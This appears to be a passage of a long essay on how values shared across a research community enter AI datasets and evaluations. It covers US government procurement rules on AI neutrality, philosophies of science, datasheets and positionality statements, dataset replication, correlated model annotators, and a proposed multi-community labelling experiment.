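Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies. They can ask vendors for more information, such as system prompts and bias test results, and can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo sets no test or passing score for neutrality. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply its rules to them. It remains in force in December 2026 and will expire a year later unless OMB extends it.

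Agencies have since added rules of their own. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard AI clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency accepted some of the comments and, on October 1, issued a version for immediate use ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gives its effective date as October 19. On October 23, Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the Defense Department had sent its buyers guidance on the same two principles.

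The ban covers only judgments built in intentionally, and people rarely build in a shared assumption on purpose. Reports from agency staff might expose some of these assumptions, if the staff have different outlooks from the developers. But OMB doesn't specifically ask vendors who judged the replies or who wrote the instructions. The two principles could also conflict. If training a model on facts makes it lean left, as in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, a developer who corrects the lean by hand is intentionally adjusting the model's politics.

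### How the three views would judge the charge

A follower of Harding would have to take the charge seriously, because her argument about undetected values applies to any value that a community shares. But Harding also thinks that some values improve research, so her follower wouldn't accept that a concern for equality distorts a model just because most developers share it. The old difficulty about which outsiders count also arises here. Being outnumbered in AI companies wouldn't be enough to make conservatives marginalised, and the White House supports their complaint.

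The survey by Zhang and colleagues is more awkward for this follower. Models seldom offer replies that appeal to tradition or to economic and physical security, and some of the people who want such replies are surely poor or devout people with little influence over AI. Someone who started from their lives might criticise some of the same progressive defaults as the executive order does.

For a follower of Longino, what matters is whether people who disagree with developers can criticise them and get a response, not whether conservatives are marginalised. Published audits and channels for complaints help with this, but secret instructions for annotators don't. The purchasing rules are a mixed case. The government may reasonably decide what it buys, but a company that changes its model to keep a contract has given in to a customer's power rather than been persuaded.

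Defenders of value-free science would probably like the principle of truth-seeking but distrust most of the measurements. A model that gets facts wrong in one party's favour is faulty, but favouring one tax policy isn't a factual error, and the midpoint between two parties isn't the truth. If the evidence on climate change supports one side, a balanced answer is inaccurate. These defenders would want to compare a model's error rate on factual questions whose answers embarrass the left with its error rate on an equal number whose answers embarrass the right. Such a test would be useful, but it wouldn't help the people who write instructions for preference data, because they also have to say what a good reply is when no fact settles the question.

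## Which procedures can detect a shared assumption

People who write instructions for annotators need a way to notice values that they share with all their colleagues. In each of the six cases, somebody eventually noticed such a value in a choice that had seemed neutral.

| Case | What people assumed | Who exposed it, and how | Could the field's own checks have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision dataset papers | The builders' own position doesn't affect the data | Three researchers, two of them trained mainly outside computer vision, looked for what 114 papers left out | Partly; reviewers could have asked who chose and labelled the data |
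| ImageNet's categories of people | A noun with enough confirmed pictures is a usable category | A media scholar and an artist examined the labels; ImageNet's team had people rate how easily each category brings a picture to mind | Yes, with ratings that psychologists already used |
| Toxicity labels | Any competent reader can judge a post from its text alone | Language researchers sorted tweets by dialect and told some annotators about the dialect or the author's likely race | Yes, once linguists' work had suggested where to look |
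| Quality filters | Text that resembles encyclopedias, books and news is better text | Language researchers, borrowing an idea from sociolinguistics, scored school newspapers | Yes, although the filter's accuracy gave no hint of a problem |
| MMLU | The same knowledge is worth testing everywhere | AI researchers in many countries asked 200 annotators which questions depend on a culture | Yes, by asking people in other countries to read the questions |
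| Preference data | The replies on offer cover what people want | AI researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries | Yes, with a method familiar to pollsters |

The last column overstates how easily the field could have found these assumptions, because they look easy to find in hindsight. In most rows, a suitable technique had existed for years before anyone thought to use it. Agreement scores, accuracy figures and careful repetition revealed none of the six problems. The idea of looking often came from another discipline, and insiders then did most of the measuring. A useful procedure therefore has to give a team a reason to look, and the table includes only cases where someone had such a reason.

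### Datasheets and positionality statements

The easiest procedure is to ask dataset builders to explain themselves. In a datasheet, they answer a standard set of questions about why the dataset exists, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses they advise against. They can also write a positionality statement, which briefly describes their backgrounds and how these may have influenced the work.

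Dataset builders fill in forms when a conference requires them to. NeurIPS began requiring an explicit licence in 2022 and disclosure of any use of language models in 2023, according to *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, and added requirements for structured metadata and a formal checklist in 2025. The metadata rule seems to have worked. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of the 497 papers in the 2025 dataset track had a description in Croissant, a machine-readable format. Of the 71 that didn't, 69 gave no public address for their data.

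Encouragement can also affect what authors say about people. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that 72% of language datasets in the NeurIPS track included a description of the speech context, compared with 17% in data journals.

Authors say much less about themselves. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral et al., 2024) scored 30 datasets from 2021 to 2023 on 18 criteria. All 30 teams explained their purpose, but none passed on "context awareness", because none had written a positionality statement. *Whose Personae?* (2025) also found none in a set of AI conference papers on synthetic personas, although these papers are about representing people.

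The score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bhardwaj and colleagues made a dedicated statement the minimum requirement. A team that discussed its assumptions at length under another heading would fail, while one that listed its members' nationalities would probably pass. Only their higher standard requires reflection on how a field's ideas about knowledge affect its assumptions. They also found that the share of datasets with a datasheet or similar document fell from 80% in 2021 to 50% in 2023, but with about ten datasets from each year, that is a fall from eight to five, which could easily be chance.

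The documents that do exist vary in quality. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues found that 6 of 25 datasets had no such document and that some teams had altered the standard templates and left out important details. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* reports that the origins of datasets are often unclear because their makers describe filtering and curation ambiguously. This is a serious gap because dataset makers make some of their most consequential choices when they filter.

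A form can sometimes help people report what they would otherwise overlook. If a form had required the team that labelled the 200 comments to say which dialects its annotators spoke, someone might have seen the problem. But whoever wrote that question would already have known that dialect matters, so forms are much more useful for spreading a discovery to other teams than for making a new one.

Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, argue that rigorous work includes disclosing the norms and values that influence a project so that other people can dispute them. Their own positionality statement describes their disciplines and the trends in AI research that worried them, but not their race or gender. Those details are probably more useful than race or gender to someone looking for their assumptions. They also cite a hypothesis by Geiger and co-authors that researchers in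 fields with widely shared standards follow those standards more often but report doing so less. If so, researchers will write least about the assumptions they share most widely.

*Positionality and Its Problems*, an article in a psychology journal, argues that no positionality statement can be credible, because an author's position limits what the author can say about that position. This is a good objection to relying on authors' insight, but a statement may still contain facts that mean more to a reader than to the author. An annotator who writes "I grew up in Oslo and have never lived elsewhere" need not know why this matters for a particular comment.

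The article also says that science corrects bias collectively, so biographical details are unnecessary. But Harding argues that a collective process catches only the values on which its members differ. The article's remaining objection, that disclosure undermines the impartiality of research, raises a practical problem. *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2024) surveyed 21 researchers who had studied diversity and inclusion. Even among them, most applied positionality only implicitly. The obstacles included anonymous review and the belief in their field that its research is objective. Conferences could keep review anonymous by asking for positionality statements after accepting a paper.

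Other critics want more reflection and think the statements hinder it. Subramani (2026), in *Complicity or accountability?*, describes "thin" statements in global health and bioethics, in which authors list their social categories as if working through a checklist. An author can confess to privilege, appear honest, and change nothing about who gets the funding or sets the agenda. Subramani draws on experience of conferences and articles, and doesn't count how often this happens. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found something similar in dataset papers, whose authors tended to discuss ethics only as far as the conference's checklist required.

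Pownall and Cordoba, in *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*, reply that people influence every kind of research, including quantitative work, and that readers need the context. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that the statements help readers find anything. Glessmer (2024) quotes Patricia Nayna Schwerdtle, who is amazed that the practice is spreading without evidence that it achieves its aim. A fairly simple test would be to give two groups of reviewers the same datasets, attach statements for only one group, and count the confirmed faults each group finds.

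### Building the dataset again

Rebuilding a dataset can show how much it depends on steps that its makers considered routine. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals. Crowdworkers checked these pictures, mixed with some of the originals for comparison, much as they had for the first dataset. A picture's selection frequency was the share of workers who clicked on it. Students had labelled the original CIFAR-10, so two graduate students on the new team labelled the new version.

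Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet pictures and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 pictures. Recht and colleagues then made two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, changing only the selection rule.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
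| Choose among pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most often selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked all three sets by hand and removed pictures with wrong labels, so each is a defensible version of the same test. Yet changing the rule shifted accuracy by more than the gaps between nearly all the modern networks they tested. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the rule matters less for choosing a model than for claims such as "better than humans".

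Recht and colleagues had ruled out several explanations for the drop of 11.8 points and suspected small differences in how people had labelled the pictures. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that much of the drop came from how the new pictures were matched to the originals by selection frequency. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so an unclear picture could get a high selection frequency by luck. A high frequency usually meant a clear picture among the originals, which had already been through one selection, but it was more likely to be luck in the unsorted Flickr pool. The new pictures that seemed to match the originals were therefore harder on average.

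Engstrom and colleagues explain this with coins. Suppose one pile contains only two-headed coins and another only fair ones. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads each time, about one in a thousand. Both kinds of coin now have the same record, so nobody can tell them apart by studying it more carefully, but a few more flips would distinguish them.

Their simplest model gives a formula for the size of the effect. If *n* workers judge each picture, the share of the new test set that in effect comes from the unsorted pool is

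*s* / (*n* + *s*)

where *s* depends on how selection frequencies vary in the pool. In the example they plot, *s* is 4. Ten workers would then leave 4/14, or 29%, of the new set unsorted, and 40 workers would leave 9%.

When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. In the earlier measurement, the new pictures had scored slightly higher. Correcting for the bias reduced the unexplained drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. Defenders of the value-free ideal can fairly claim this as a success, because ordinary statistics explained about two-thirds of the drop and nobody had to examine their values to find the fault.

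Neither team changed the categories, though, and a faithful copy of a test set repeats every assumption in the instructions for making it. "Bridegroom" is one of the contest's 1,000 categories, so each new test set contains ten more images that crowdworkers recognised as bridegrooms based on what they expect a bridegroom to look like.

*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) takes the opposite approach and compares ImageNet with a collection that other people put together differently. To explain the differences, it identifies a mechanism in dataset design that can move a collection further from the natural range of images. Such comparisons can reveal choices that a copy would preserve. But the collections being compared differ in many ways at once, so it may be hard to tell which difference matters.

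### Several ground truths for one task

The several ground truths that Højberg and colleagues recommend fall between a copy and a wholly different dataset, but their results need to be compared carefully. On Martian terrain, the rise from 74% with 14 terrain types to 92% with five is little evidence of which scheme is better. If the types were equally common, random guessing would score 7% with 14 and 20% with five, and confusing two types that the team later merged no longer counts as a mistake. The team made the second scheme after the first gave a disappointing score, which is normal in software development but a poor way to decide which terrain differences matter for a rover.

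Another Martian example shows that a choice need not express a value. A team cataloguing fresh impact craters counted a crater as fresh only if the team had pictures of the site from before and after the impact. It probably mislabeled some fresh craters because the collection had no earlier pictures of those sites. A second ground truth based on other pictures would help to expose these errors without any discussion of politics.

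Högberg and colleagues accept that extra datasets cost money but argue that overestimating a model's performance may cost more. They mention a medical case in which undocumented processing had made public MRI data artificially easy, and a model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans.

Under this proposal, even a well-funded team can vary only the choices it recognises as choices. The team with the 200 comments could publish one version that required two votes to label a comment "offensive" and another that required three, but both would contain the mistake about the dialect. The method becomes much more powerful if people outside the team build the alternative version.

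### Declaring a standpoint in advance

A team can also state its values before it starts and build the data from them. Mehner, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) did this in *A database to support the evaluation of gender biases in GPT-4o output*, using norms drawn from feminist standpoint theory and Haraway. They describe themselves as white women who mostly grew up in Germany. One of their norms is that a language model should disclose its standpoint and not claim to be neutral, so they asked GPT-4o, "What is your standpoint?" and "Are your answers neutral?" They also tested whether it associated traits such as rationality with men. They repeated the conversations after telling the model to act as a man, a woman or a non-binary person, and published 16,720 prompts and answers.

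The declaration makes the database easier to criticise. A reader who thinks a model should simply give its most accurate answer can see which prompts depend on the opposite view. Mehner and colleagues say that their theory led them to include non-binary people, whom similar tests often leave out. They also say that another theory of justice could have supplied the norms.

But they didn't compare their database with one a similar team built without a declaration, so nobody knows whether declaring a standpoint exposed anything the team hadn't already noticed. They also write that every knowing subject has a standpoint, whereas Harding treats a standpoint as something people achieve through criticism. A team that uses their definition, which is easier to meet, may describe itself without going on to criticize its assumptions.

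Their method also includes a choice that the declaration doesn't cover. To test whether GPT-4o associated non-binary people with negative traits, they needed lists of positive and negative words, and they had GPT-4o rate the candidate words. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the model associates with words it treats as negative. But if the model's idea of a negative trait were biased, the test would be using biased word lists to measure bias. A second team with different norms could choose its own words and judge the same answers, which would show how much the declared standpoint affects the result.

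### Involving other people

In participatory curation, the people a dataset describes or affects help decide what goes into it. The project that divided MMLU's questions by culture came fairly close to this, because it used community members as well as professional annotators, and their marks determined how the published benchmark was split. A team working only in the United States might not have thought to look for questions that depend on a culture. But the annotators were marking questions others had written, so someone who noticed that a test of legal knowledge contained nothing about Nigerian law could not fix that by marking the American questions.

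Three speakers of African American Language checked web text for the study of 12 corpora, and they confirmed fewer than half of the documents that a standard statistical model had identified as being in the dialect. This exposed a weakness in a tool that critics of biased datasets had relied on for years. The speakers were able to expose it because the researchers asked them a question whose answer could count against the study.

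Participants will also disagree, as people did about reclaimed slurs, so involving them doesn't produce a single correct label. Teams need to decide beforehand what participants may change, because participants who can only choose among existing labels are doing the same job as annotators.

A team that can't recruit anyone new may still learn from the annotators it already has. *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity* (Cambo, 2022) describes a way of grouping annotators by their judgments instead of by race or gender. Each annotator gets a "fingerprint", a record of the items they labelled and the labels they chose, and software groups people with similar fingerprints. Cambo and Darren Gergle demonstrated this on Wikipedia comments that over 3,000 annotators had labelled for toxicity.

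This avoids having to guess in advance which groups matter. The software doesn't explain why a group's members agree, and they might have misunderstood the instructions in the same way. Above all, it works only where annotators already disagree, and on the 30 friendly comments the two original annotators have identical fingerprints.

### Language models as annotators and auditors

A team can use the same method to find out whose judgments a model resembles. This matters because models now label a lot of data, and a team might add a second or third model as a cheap check on the first.

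Extra models help only if they make different mistakes, and there is reason to doubt that they do. All 21 models in the five-country survey leaned towards secular replies and individual autonomy, even though they came from several companies. This shared preference is not a measure of labelling errors, but models that prefer the same replies could easily make the same mistakes when they judge which reply is better.

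Suppose each model's error on an item has a correlation of *r* with every other model's. Averaging *k* models then removes only as much error as averaging

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. If *r* is 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent models and a hundred are worth just under two. Even a very large panel can't do better than 1/*r*.

A team can check whether two models share errors by testing them on items with known answers. Suppose each item has one right answer and four wrong ones that are equally likely to be chosen. Two independent models that both get an item wrong will choose the same wrong answer 25% of the time. If they do so 70% of the time, the second model is a poor check on the first. In practice, some wrong answers are usually more likely to be chosen than others, so the team should also calculate this rate for pairs of people. It can't use this test for a label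 like "offensive" until it has decided whose reading counts as correct, and a shared assumption could affect that decision.

An auditing model can also share the preferences of the model that supplied the standard. For example, the educational filter for web text imitates Llama 3's ratings. An auditing model that favored the same style as Llama 3 would have rated the filtered text highly too.

Models may be more useful for proposing objections than for voting. A model whose training text included the research on toxicity labels could probably warn a team about dialects, and could do so for every item in a long set of instructions. It would then work like an unusually thorough datasheet, with the same weakness, because it will mostly suggest problems that people have already written about. Asking the model to act as a speaker of one of those dialects is riskier, because it will answer from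 what its training text contains about such speakers, and filters may have removed much of what they wrote themselves.

### What repetition inside one community can measure

The limits of rebuilding, adding annotators and adding models have a common statistical explanation. Suppose a team's result is the sum of three parts:

result = common part + community's part + team's part

The team's part covers accidents and individual habits and differs between teams, while the community's part is the same for every team in it. Comparing repetitions of the work within the community therefore shows only the variation between teams. Averaging more repetitions reduces the effect of the teams' parts but does not change the community's part.

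If five teams of outsiders label the 200 comments and find 44, 45, 45, 45 and 46 offensive, the average is 45 and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 44 to 46. Suppose five teams of dialect speakers then find 14, 15, 15, 15 and 16. Each set of results looks extremely reliable, but the averages differ by 30 comments. Another hundred teams of outsiders would narrow the first interval without revealing this difference.

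The confidence interval correctly describes what other teams from the same community would find, but readers mistake it for a description of the comments. An assumption shared within a community can appear only as variation between communities. Both sets of teams might assume, for instance, that every comment deserves a yes or a no. That assumption would then be part of what their results have in common, and a third community would have to expose it.

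The study of four face datasets did roughly this when it compared disagreement within each dataset with disagreement between them. But it had to use existing datasets, whose makers had worked from different pictures and for different purposes.

### An experiment with several communities

A planned experiment could keep those things the same. Organisers might recruit five teams from each of four communities: language researchers, volunteer moderators of online forums, speakers of the dialect, and lawyers who handle harassment cases. Every team would get the same pool of 50,000 comments, the same budget, six weeks, and a one-sentence brief: "Build a dataset that will help a website find offensive comments." The brief has to be vague so that the organisers can see how each team interprets it.

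Each team would work separately, keep a dated log of its choices, including categories it considered and dropped, and apply its own instructions to the same 500 comments. The organisers could then compare the differences between communities with those between teams in the same community. They could also shuffle the community names among the 20 teams many times, recalculating the gap each time, to find out how often chance alone would produce one as large.

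Swapping the two groups' instructions would help to locate the cause of the difference. If the researchers' annotators produced the moderators' labels under the moderators' instructions, the difference would come mainly from the instructions. If their labels stayed the same, it would come from how the annotators read the comments. Annotators should also review their own answers after a few weeks, as in the study of sentence pairs, so that the organisers can remove careless mistakes before comparing the labels.

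Another five teams could each include a member of every community, all with equal authority. If these teams raised the issues that divided the four communities, Longino's diverse insiders would have detected the shared assumption without anyone giving one standpoint priority. If they quietly adopted the researchers' categories, the logs might show whether anyone had objected and what happened next.

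The experiment would have its own blind spots because the organisers would choose the communities, so they should let each participating community nominate one more. Four or five communities are also too few to estimate how much communities differ in general, and adding teams to each wouldn't help. The results would be most useful as a list of specific choices that careful people from different backgrounds made differently.

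### Telling a shared value from a well-founded belief

Divergence doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake, nor does consensus show that a community has a blind spot. For example, nearly everyone who studies mushrooms agrees that the death cap is poisonous, and a team doesn't need to recruit someone who disagrees.

One way to detect a value judgment in a label is to change the label's purpose while keeping the facts fixed. A forager and a toxicologist would both label a death cap poisonous, but they would label a species of unknown edibility differently. If the right label changes with the purpose, it contains a judgment about what matters.

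It also helps to ask what people would accept as evidence against the assumption. People who believe a word is an insult should change their minds if they learn that its speakers use it as a greeting. People who want a website to remove the word because outsiders dislike it may accept everything the speakers say and still disagree, because their dispute is about whose comfort counts rather than about a fact. The teams in the experiment could sort many of their differences this way by reading one another's logs and saying which choices they would now change and which they would defend.

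A belief can pass every test a community has thought of and still be wrong, so the best evidence comes from checks that don't depend on the community's own judgment. Good checks include predictions that could fail and agreement from people who would gain if the belief were false. Values can't be tested in the same way. People can give reasons for a value, and there are very good reasons for a rule against threats of violence, but they should present it as a rule, not as something they found in the data.

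In some cases, nobody can yet tell which kind of agreement this is. For example, the MMLU annotators judged that none of the sampled clinical questions depends on culture. Doctors from several countries could settle this by answering each question from their own national guidelines and checking whether the answers match.
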